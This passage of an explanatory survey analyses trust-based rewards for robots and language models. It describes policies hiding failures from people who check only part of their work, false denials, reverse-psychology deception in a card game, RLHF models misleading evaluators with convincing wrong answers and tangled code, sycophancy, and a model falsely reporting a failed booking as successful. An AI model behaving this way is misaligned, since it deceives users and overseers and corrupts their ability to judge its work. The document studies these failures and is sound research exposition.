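$$\Phi = \frac{\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon}{N\,w_s}\,\alpha$$

For a mission with $\gamma = 0.9$, $N = 10$ sites, a permitted loss of 30 points and $w_s = 10$, this is

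$$\Phi = \frac{2.87 \times 30}{10 \times 10}\,\alpha = 0.86\,\alpha$$

A success adds 10 to $\alpha$ and 8.6 to the potential. The robot receives this reward after ten rounds of discounting, so a success at any site is worth 0.349 × 8.6 = 3 points, and ten successes are worth exactly the permitted 30. The factor $\gamma^{-N}$ in the formula cancels the discounting.

The trust term can be negative even in a round where the robot succeeds. If $\alpha$ is 100, a success earns 0.86 × (0.9 × 110 − 100) = −0.86 points and a failure earns −8.6. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) helps explain why by splitting potential-based shaping into the change in potential and a deduction of $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$ at every step. After this success, the deduction is about 9.5 points, more than the 8.6 gained from the change in potential. The robot still does better by succeeding, but an engineer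 who looked only at the trust term in the training log would see a penalty in every round while trust was rising.

Because the term adds at most 3 points per success, the method is a weighted sum in which the permitted loss sets the weight. The weight is also lower than the guarantee requires. Honest advice in this mission is right at most 75% of the time on average, so reversed advice is right at least 25% of the time. Over ten sites, one policy can therefore average at most five more successes than another, which limits the average loss to 15 points. A designer willing to lose 30 points could double the points added for each success and keep the guarantee.

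The potential does not include the person's bad experience, $\beta$. This does no harm in a mission of fixed length, because every round without a success is a failure, so a policy with more successes always ends with more trust. Penalizing the robot for failures instead would train the same policy. But a success adds 3 points whether trust is 0.2 or 0.95, although it raises trust by different amounts in the two cases.

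### What the simulation shows

Guo and colleagues tested the method under reverse psychology. At the first site, the robot estimates the same 6% chance of a threat as in the earlier example, where honest advice is to leave the gear off. They solved for the best policy from many starting levels of trust, with these results:

| Permitted loss | Robot's advice at the first site | Trust below which false advice pays |
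|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reversed when trust is below about one half | 0.50 |
| 30 | Honest from more starting points | 0.47 |
| 300 | Honest from most starting points | 0.16 |

The last column is a calculation for a ten-site mission and doesn't come from the paper. At trust $t$, false advice saves 38.42 × (1 − 2$t$) points at this site. Honest advice is 88 percentage points more likely to count as a success, so it earns an extra 2.64 points at a permitted loss of 30 and 26.4 at 300. The calculation leaves out how the advice affects the task at later sites, but it suggests that a permitted loss of 30 does little to encourage honest advice at the start.

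The incentive grows as the mission goes on, because the value of a success stays at 3 points while discounting shrinks the task costs. At the tenth site, with the same chance of a threat, false advice gives a higher expected return only when trust is below 0.41. The incentive from the 2021 fading bonus was instead strongest at the first site.

The researchers also report that the lost task return stayed within each limit. The theorem guarantees this for the limit of 30, and the loss can't reach the limit of 300. The better and worse choices of gear differ by about 23 points per site on average, which with discounting adds up to less than 250 points from such a start, however long the mission is. The simulation is therefore evidence about how the advice changes, but it isn't a hard test of the bound. The results also omit the simulated people's final trust, so they don't show how much trust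 was gained for each point lost.

At a permitted loss of 300, starts with low trust had a higher total value than starts with high trust. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because the trust term far outweighs the task reward, and because low-trust starts may offer more opportunity to earn trust reward. The first reason is right, but the constant $-\Phi(s_1)$ explains the pattern without the second.

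In a ten-site mission at this limit, the potential is 8.6$\alpha$, and the trust term totals 30 points per success minus 5.6 times the starting value of $\alpha$. Someone who starts at $\alpha = 10$ lowers the total by 56 points, and someone who starts at $\alpha = 100$ lowers it by 560. The difference of 504 points is larger than the 300 that ten successes can earn, but it doesn't affect what the robot does, because every policy from the same start loses the same amount. A success adds 30 points from either start, so a distrusted robot has no more to gain than a trusted one.

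### Paying only for increases

A gain bonus that ignores falls in trust has the loophole described earlier. Klassen describes a similar reward that Randløv and Alstrøm used in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The Beta model allows a similar trick with trust. The following calculation uses the model's equations but does not come from any of the papers. It starts with a person who has had a lot of good experience and very little bad, at (1000, 10), and sets $w_s = 10$ and $w_f = 20$.

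| | Trust at start | Trust at end | Sum of increases | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 successes | 0.9901 | 0.9917 | 0.0016 | +0.0016 |
| 1 failure, then 19 successes | 0.9901 | 0.9754 | 0.0045 | −0.0147 |

A robot rewarded only for increases in trust gets nearly three times as much reward by failing once at the beginning, although the person ends up trusting it less. The failure lowers trust to 0.9709, which roughly triples how much it can then rise. If the robot never fails, its total reward can't exceed the difference between 1 and the person's starting trust, but repeated failures can raise the total above that limit.

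The trick also works on people with less extreme trust. Starting from (100, 50), trust increases total 0.190 over twenty successes and 0.217 over a failure followed by nineteen successes. It fails with a sceptic at (50, 100), where the totals are 0.381 and 0.373. Whether a robot would use the trick depends on how much the team loses from the failure. At a site with a 6% chance of a threat, false advice to the person at (100, 50) loses the team about 12.8 points, so the weight on trust would have to exceed roughly 480 for the extra 0.027 to outweigh the loss. If the robot can fail at something that hardly matters, a much smaller weight is enough.

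Potential-based shaping also penalizes drops in trust. If the potential is proportional to trust and there is no discounting, the robot's total shaping reward is proportional to the net change in the last column, so it loses points by failing first. Bahrpeyma notes that single steps around a loop can still earn positive rewards, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by completing the loop.

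### When the trade-off disappears

A policy gives up less expected return to gain trust, or none, when distrust lowers the return. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* models teams in which people with less trust are less willing to work with the robot, which affects task outcomes. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports that people become less willing to give a robot more work after repeated errors, even after only two.

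This changes the front in the three-policy example. In the earlier variant, where people leave the system running with a probability equal to their trust, B dominates A, and going from B to C lowers the return by 4.2 points instead of 26. If people are less forgiving and the probability is the square of their trust, the returns are 16 for A, 47 for B and 56.7 for C. C then has both the highest return and the highest trust, so the trade-off disappears.

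The trade-off can also arise because the task reward omits the later effects of losing trust. The rescue robot's reward covers a single mission, so the robot loses no points if its false advice later leads the person to stop using it. Suppose the robot is worth 100 points to the team on each of the next ten missions. Giving up 30 points now is worthwhile if the extra trust makes the person more than 3 percentage points more likely to keep using the robot. A designer who can estimate this effect should include the later missions in the task reward, which gives the robot a reason to protect trust without a guess at how much weight trust should get.

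## How a policy can gain trust without becoming more reliable

Rewarding a robot for being trusted makes it more reliable only to the extent that people can see how reliable it is, and usually they see just part of its work. Let $r$ be the robot's actual reliability and $q$ its perceived reliability, taken here as the share of successes among the cases people check. Then

$$q - r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{success},\ \text{checked})}{P(\text{checked})}$$

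The covariance is positive when people are more likely to check a success than a failure, and zero when they check at random. A policy can therefore raise $q$ by succeeding more often or by failing in cases that people don't check.

### Fifty checks out of a hundred

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 cases and people check 50 of them.

| | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
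| All 100 cases | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 50 random checks, on average | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 50 checks that miss most failures | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| The 50 cases left unchecked | 32 | 18 | 64% |

Random checks would find two or fewer failures only about once in 23,000 tries, so the 96% is unlikely to be luck. The robot probably behaves differently when people are around. A warehouse robot, for example, might stack boxes slowly in front of the supervisor and hurry at night. This can happen without anyone programming it, because if only the failures people see reduce their trust, training doesn't penalize the others.

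The policy can also influence what people see. In the table-clearing simulation, the trust-maximising robot reached for the wine glass first, when people were most likely to step in and therefore not see it fail.

In the Beta model with the earlier weights of 10 and 20, trust in this robot settles at 0.92 if people count only the cases they check, and at 0.67 if they check at random. A robot that fails 30 times but lets people see only one failure looks 98% reliable. If the reward depends only on trust, training will select it over the robot that fails 20 times.

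### Goodhart's law

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that training on an imperfect measure at first improves performance on the true objective, but past a certain point further training reduces it. This happens with high probability across a wide range of simulated problems.

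Training a robot to be trusted makes it more reliable at first, because an untrained robot fails everywhere and fixing its common mistakes reduces both visible and hidden failures. Once the easy fixes run out, hiding a failure may be easier than preventing it. If the robot can also save time by taking less care in cases that nobody checks, its reliability starts to fall while trust keeps rising.

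Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of the problem. They compare a policy's true expected return $J(\pi)$ with $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the return as it looks to a person who sees only part of what happens and fills in the rest from their own beliefs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, call the difference the evaluation error, $\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$. If $\pi^*$ is truly the best policy and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is the one that looks best, then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) \ge J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$, and substituting the definition gives

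$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})$$

A worse policy can look best only if people's error in its favour is at least as large as its shortfall in return. For example, a robot that is 80% reliable but looks 96% reliable will look better than one that is 90% reliable and judged accurately, because the 16-point error exceeds the 10-point gap in reliability.

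Lang and colleagues also prove that such a policy must misbehave in at least one of two ways if what happened fully determines what people see. In *deceptive inflation*, people overestimate the policy more than they would the best one. In *overjustification*, people underestimate the policy less than they would the best one, but the effort of convincing them lowers the true return. A delivery robot would be overjustifying if it took every parcel past the supervisor's desk to show that it had the right one. By their definition, a policy deceives people if it scores better by systematically giving them false beliefs, whether or not it intends to. The same theory applies to language models that mislead the people who rate them.

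### A card game with unseen mistakes

*ToP-ToM* shows trained policies exploiting this kind of gap. In the card game Cheat, a player puts cards face down and claims, for example, that they are three queens. Anyone who doubts the claim can call "cheat", which turns the cards over. A robot that knows whether the opponent is cheating advises a simulated player on whether to call. The player doesn't know that the robot has this information.

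Trust follows the Beta model, except that the robot's record counts only when the player calls, because the cards otherwise stay face down.

| Opponent | Robot's advice | If the player calls | If the player doesn't call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Don't call (right) | Good experience, +1.2 | No change |
| Honest | Call (wrong) | Bad experience, +1.2 | No change |
| Cheating | Call (right) | Good experience, +0.8 | No change |
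| Cheating | Don't call (wrong) | Bad experience, +0.8 | No change |

Much as in the reverse-psychology model, a distrustful player tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises. If the opponent is cheating, the robot can say "don't call", and the player then calls and sees from the cards that the advice was bad. If the opponent is honest, the robot can say "call", and the player doesn't call, so nobody finds out that the advice was wrong.

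The researchers recorded 8,000 games in which the robot gave random advice, and trained three policies on some of them. The first earned reward only for cards, at 0.1 points for each card the player lost or the opponent gained. The second also earned points equal to the estimated trust, between 0 and 1, in every round. The third, after which the paper is named, earned the trust points only when trust was below 0.5. One passage in the paper reverses this condition, but the formula and the discussion of the results both apply the trust points at low trust.

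The counts below cover cases where trust was below 0.5 and the player did the opposite of the robot's wrong advice. Accuracy is how often the player judged the opponent correctly.

| Policy | Wrong advice, exposed | Wrong advice, unseen | Accuracy at low trust | Accuracy at high trust | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random advice | – | – | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Cards only | 3,484 | 454 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
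| Trust term always on | 1,338 | 1,547 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Trust term at low trust | 192 | 1,468 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The researchers conclude that the third policy best balances trust and team performance. They think the robot should use reverse psychology only when the opponent is honest, because it then helps the team without damaging trust. Total cases of successful misleading advice fell by 58%, from 3,938 to 1,660, which gives their conclusion some support.

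Total deception fell, but the part the player couldn't discover more than tripled, and its share of the total rose from 12% to 88%. For a designer who wants an honest robot, this increase matters more than the lower total, because the player's trust is no longer evidence of what the robot is doing.

Team performance also suffered considerably. When trust was low, the player's accuracy was 0.42 with advice from a robot that had correct information about whether the opponent was cheating, compared with 0.53 with random advice.

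The reward may explain this. With trust at 0.49, the robot earns 0.49 points a round from the trust term, as much as it would for a swing of about five cards. With trust at 0.51, it earns nothing from the term. The term therefore rewards keeping trust just below one half. Because the overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies at low and high trust, the table can also be used to estimate how often trust was low. It was low in about 30% of decisions for the third policy and 12% for the one whose trust term was always on. Rounding in the table makes these estimates imprecise, but not by enough to explain the difference between them.

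One strategy that would fit these figures is to tell distrustful players to call regardless of what the opponent has done. They would mostly not call, so the cards would stay face down and trust would not change.

All the participants in this experiment were simulated. The exact accuracies need some caution because the best reported figure is slightly higher than the printed formula for the player's choices allows. Under that formula, the player could be right at most about 73% of the time, whatever the advice.

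### Denials and explanations

A robot can also protect trust by talking about its failures. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* tested denials, apologies, and short and long explanations in an online study of hospital deliveries with 16 participants. For each of 60 deliveries, participants either sent a robot by itself or steered it by remote control.

The robots succeeded 75% of the time regardless of what they told people after a failure. If people trusted them more after one message than another, the robots gained that trust without becoming more reliable.

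| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | Time at high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 | 73% |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 | 65% |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 | 59% |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the fitted model and does not appear in the paper. It shows how often people would give the robot a delivery to a single room. They always did so when their trust was high, and did so 51% of the time when it was low. With a policy that denied failures when people trusted it and gave long explanations when they didn't, the robot would be given 76% of these deliveries without becoming more reliable.

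Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust. Long explanations were the best messages for repairing it, but a successful delivery restored low trust twice as often. The researchers suggest that the long explanations worked because they described a remedy, such as a staff member having cleaned the robot's camera "so this won't happen again". But the robot's success rate was fixed, so it kept failing just as often.

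Keeping trust high also lowered the participants' expected scores, because people who trusted the robot more gave it more deliveries. A delivery by the robot earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, for an average of 12.5, while steering the robot by hand earned 30. Giving the robot more deliveries did save the participants some work.

The researchers advise against having a robot deny fault when it is at fault, but see no problem with a truthful denial. Rewarding a policy for trust gives it no incentive to avoid false denials unless somebody checks whether its denials are true.

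Other evidence on denial is mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which blaming outside factors repaired trust better than any other explanation. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame did better than denial, which sometimes did worse than no response. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation. The delivery study had only 16 participants, so its ranking may not hold elsewhere.

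Words may also change how people feel more than what they believe. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a robot's expressions improved people's feelings about the interaction but only partly repaired their belief that the robot was reliable and capable. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis of 22 studies which found that apologies don't always help. This would limit a policy that relies on talk, but training would still favour the words that raised trust most.

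### Taking advantage of trust

A policy can also exploit the trust people already have. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies people who don't know a robot's objective and try to infer it from the robot's actions. It calls these people trusting if they assume that the robot isn't choosing its actions to influence them.

In the main example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates a round, but they can't carry at the same time. Both earn a point for every plate on the table at the end. Both also lose points for carrying, and they lose more for the second plate in a round than for the first. If the person knows that carrying is easy for the robot, the robot brings all four plates.

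With a trusting person, the robot brings only one plate in the first round. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates in the second round.

| | Plates on the table | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's costs | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person trusts the robot's actions | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points, while the person loses 2 and the table is one plate short. A suspicious person avoids being tricked if they already have good reason to think carrying is easy for the robot. If they start with no idea how hard carrying is for it, the trick works on them too.

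Misleading behaviour can also benefit both the robot and the person. In a simulated table-pushing task, the robot first pulled the table away from the goal, which convinced the person to take over, and both did better as a result. But if the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, this strategy could do worse than simply helping.

Losey and Sadigh then had ten people balance a simulated pole together with a robot that sometimes unbalanced it on purpose to get them more involved. People contributed more (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05). They felt they understood this robot about as well as one that always helped, with average ratings of 5.05 and 5.45 out of 7, yet they wrongly concluded that keeping the pole upright wasn't the robot's goal. A designer who asked people only how well they understood the robot would have missed the deception.

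### Signals between vehicles

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, design signals that become less truthful as trust rises. A self-driving car and a human driver reach a junction together. The car intends to go 20% of the time and to stop otherwise, and it can signal by nudging forward. It always nudges when it intends to go, but it also nudges with probability $b$ when it intends to stop, so that the driver will be careful more often.

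Trust $\theta$ is the weight the driver gives to the signal, with the rest going to what they believed beforehand. In the simulated example, the driver gives way once they think there is at least a 40% chance that the car will go. The car therefore uses the largest $b$ that still produces this belief:

$$(1-\theta)\times 0.2 \;+\; \theta\times\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,b} \;=\; 0.4$$

The next table gives the solution for three levels of trust and the driver's average payoff at each. The averages use the paper's values, where driving on earns 1 if the car stops and −3 if it goes, and caution earns −1 if the car stops and 0 if it goes.

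| Driver's trust | Chance that a stopping car nudges | Share of nudges from cars that then stop | Driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 47% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 38% | 60% | 0.20 |

If the driver's trust is below 0.25, no signal can persuade them. At 0.25, the car can persuade them only if its signals are always true, and as trust rises above that, it can send more false signals and still persuade them. A driver with complete trust earns 0.20 on average, the same as without any signals.

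Peng and colleagues consider the method transparent because the car commits to its rule in advance and the driver knows the rule. A fully rational driver who knows the rule isn't deceived, since they know that many nudges mean nothing. But real drivers are unlikely to know how often a particular car nudges before stopping. Someone who took each nudge at face value would be wrong nearly half the time at a trust of 0.6.

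In an hour of simulated traffic at that level of trust, the method caused no collisions, while a version that wrongly assumed complete trust had collisions in 20% of encounters. Cars that never signalled had no collisions either, but they always gave way and held up traffic. The simulated drivers' trust stayed constant no matter how many nudges failed. Peng and colleagues leave changing trust to future work, so the simulation can't test whether the signals would keep working if trust changed.

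Mun and colleagues did test repeated encounters with people. Their merging car, the one that shifts between earning trust and keeping drivers guessing, measures trust mainly by how certain the driver is about what it will do. The cost it tries to keep low when pursuing trust is

$$0.9\,H^2 + 0.1\,(1-\phi)^2$$

where $\phi$ is the driver's estimated belief that the car will give way, and $H$ is the uncertainty in that belief, from 0 to 1. A car that drivers are sure will give way has a cost of 0. One that they are sure will force its way in has a cost of only 0.1, compared with 0.925 for a car that leaves them completely unsure. The measure therefore rewards predictability whether or not the car is considerate, and nothing in it depends on how safely the car drives.

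The version that switches between the two settings starts acting unpredictably when $\phi$ rises above 0.7, or when fewer than 60% of its recent merges have succeeded. The change therefore comes once drivers have learned to expect it to give way. Drivers found this version harder to anticipate than the one optimized only for trust (a median of 4 out of 7, compared with 6).

To rate their trust, drivers judged whether the car behaved safely. Their ratings of the three versions differed greatly, although all three planned under the same safety limit. Some versions may still have come closer to other cars, but predictability probably explains much of the difference in trust.

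### When deception defeats itself

A common reply is that deception can't work for long. Trust builds slowly and one discovered lie can destroy it, so a policy trained to be trusted over many encounters should learn to be honest. Some evidence supports this. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites findings that apologies, explanations and promises stop working as failures accumulate.

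In both cases, people saw the failures. The reply fails if the failures stay hidden, as with the cards that stay face down in *ToP-ToM*. More rounds of that game would give the robot more chances to mislead the player without raising the risk of discovery. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between true and apparent return would disappear if people knew exactly what the policy does and reasoned perfectly about it. But someone who sees only the favourable cases can't learn exactly what the policy does, however long they work with the robot.

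People must also blame the robot for the failure. Someone who believes the robot's denial may conclude that the hospital's room list was wrong and trust the robot as much as before. The delivery experiment made denials easier to believe by giving the robot a different name each time, so nobody could notice that the same robot kept making excuses. A company with a large fleet of identical robots could create the same problem by accident.

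A failure that people see must also stay in their minds to lower their trust. In Violette and colleagues' video study, an immediate success cancelled out a failure, so a policy could learn to follow each visible failure with an easy success.

Finally, the loss of trust has to come soon enough to count in training. Suppose trust falls five times as much when people discover a hidden failure as when the robot admits one:

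- If discovery would be immediate, hiding the failure pays only when the chance of discovery is below 20%.
- If discovery would come ten rounds later and the discount factor is 0.9, hiding pays whenever the chance is below 57%.
- If discovery would come sixteen or more rounds later, hiding pays even when discovery is certain.

As with the rescue robot, a loss that comes after the mission ends doesn't count at all.

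Training over longer periods helps only if the simulated people react to deception as real people would. The Beta model treats a discovered lie as one more failure. If the person who starts at (100, 50) discovers a hidden failure after twenty successes, trust falls by 0.046 instead of 0.078, because the person has already seen more successes. The simulated person never concludes that the robot has been lying and that its earlier successes may be false too. A policy trained with such people is penalized little for lying, even if real users would stop using the robot after discovering a lie.

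## Human approval as a reward for language models

In most of the robot studies, designers wrote a formula for how people react to success and failure. Developers of language models such as ChatGPT instead use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns the reward from real people's judgements. Evaluators say which of the model's answers they prefer, not how much they trust the model.

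### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF starts with a model that can already write answers. Evaluators, often paid workers, see a question with two answers and pick the better one. It would cost too much to have people judge every answer the model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, fitted so that

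$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = S\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad S(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If 75% of evaluators prefer one answer to another, its score should be about 1.1 points higher.

The language model is the policy, the conversation so far is the state, and the answer is the action. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

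The second part penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. It uses the same divergence that Gong and Zhang used to keep a robot's behaviour close to what people expect. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the score has more influence on the policy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known solution to this problem: the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and 75% of evaluators prefer the first. The trained policy gives the first answer 75% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and 99.6% of the time if $\beta$ is 5. Training can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that only a moderate majority of evaluators prefer.

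### What approval measures

An evaluator who can check an answer can approve it for being right. One who can't has to go by how believable it looks. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and evaluators accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 48 + 16 = 64%. The developer can raise it to 68% in either of two ways:

- The model gets ten more answers right, and evaluators accept the same shares as before.
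- The model gets no better, but evaluators accept 50% of its wrong answers.

The reward is the same for both, and the second may be easier to learn.

Approving a single answer is different from trusting the system that produced it. A user who doesn't trust the model may approve an answer only after checking every line. Another may trust the model and still rate an answer poorly because it contains unwelcome news. The evaluator is also often not the person who later relies on the model. Approval is at best a proxy for trust, much like predictability in the driving studies. Approval and trust can both rise when wrong answers look right.

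### Training on approval and training on correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

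The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students who knew Python for the programs. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version wrote each answer. They earned more for correct verdicts.

Two of the three training runs were on questions and used reward models. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The third run was on programs, for which there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers simulated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, though real people judged the results.

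| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. If it is treated as constant, the first two columns of results can be used to calculate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers, though the paper does not do this. The change in approval is the increase in wrongly accepted answers minus the increase in wrongly rejected ones, and the change in the error rate is the sum of the two increases. The share of programs wrongly accepted rose by about 14.3 percentage points and the share wrongly rejected hardly rose, so practically all the extra approval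 went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval.

Evaluators also rejected more right answers, by about 4.8 points, with the reward learned from judgements of arguments. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than chance, partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, which is an error whenever the answer is right.

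Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on programs from the trained model. Reduced effort does not explain this, since evaluators spent slightly longer on those programs (558 seconds against 540). The programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators shifted from reading the code to running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

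On the questions, the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. When the trained model was wrong, it defended its answer consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model for giving the right answer to a question or writing a program that passed all the tests. They had people evaluate 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less than in the other runs. The reward for questions did not depend on the quality of the argument, so the arguments were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "unsure". On programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

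The control shows that the training method could improve correctness when the reward depended on it. It also shows that approval is a poor way to choose between models, because a developer who compared them on approval alone would prefer the ones that had become more misleading.

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and a model rewarded for passing two simple tests is likely to write programs that handle only simple cases. The results with Chatbot Arena are harder to dismiss, because developers widely used its ratings to evaluate models. Detecting the problem from the model's internal activations also failed. The method had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but was little better than guessing here.

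### How agreement grows

Evaluators may also favour answers that agree with the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. Shapira and colleagues work out when RLHF makes sycophancy worse.

Suppose a question reveals a false belief, and the original model agrees with that belief 30% of the time. If evaluators prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 62% of the time, agreeing answers score about 0.5 points more. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$, so the policy agrees 41% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 76% of the time if $\beta$ is 4. A model that is confident in the correct answer and starts at 1% reaches only 7% even when $\beta$ is 4.

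Training can reduce agreement even when evaluators prefer it in most comparisons. When the reward model fits the choices exactly, the average score gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the chance that the agreeing answer wins. Suppose one agreeing answer competes with ten equally common corrections. It beats nine of them 60% of the time, but beats the tenth, an outstanding one, only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so corrections score higher on average and training reduces agreement. The outstanding correction has this effect only if the original model can write it.

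The researchers measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistaken belief above correction. They added a mistaken belief, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions, then had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest. An RLHF-trained version of the model was more sycophantic overall than the version before it, so the harmful cases seem to have outweighed the helpful ones in that instance.

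Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would bring agreement back to 30%. They prove that the right penalty prevents an increase in agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty also requires a detector for such agreement. An answer can agree implicitly, for instance by leaving out certain facts, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

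They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. An outside evaluator may not share the user's mistake.

### When users supply the reward

OpenAI had already trained on its users' ratings. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

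OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

The release process failed in a similar way. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a trial because of the same behaviour that should block its release. OpenAI has since said that it will block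 releases over behaviour problems even when trial results look good.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used ratings from simulated users to train a small model that already had safety training. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings when told about it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

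In another setting, simulated users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. The model learned to encourage those 2% and to give the others sound advice.

Suppose 98 of 100 users prefer sound advice and 2 prefer encouragement, and each user gives +1 for the kind of answer they prefer and −1 for the other. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 − 2 = 96 points, and giving everyone encouragement earns −96. A policy that can tell the two groups apart earns 100. The gain is small, but nothing in the reward penalizes it. General tests can also miss this harm because it is targeted. With 2% of users vulnerable, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language were no different from before training.

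Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data made little difference, even when it was 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations reduced harm in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

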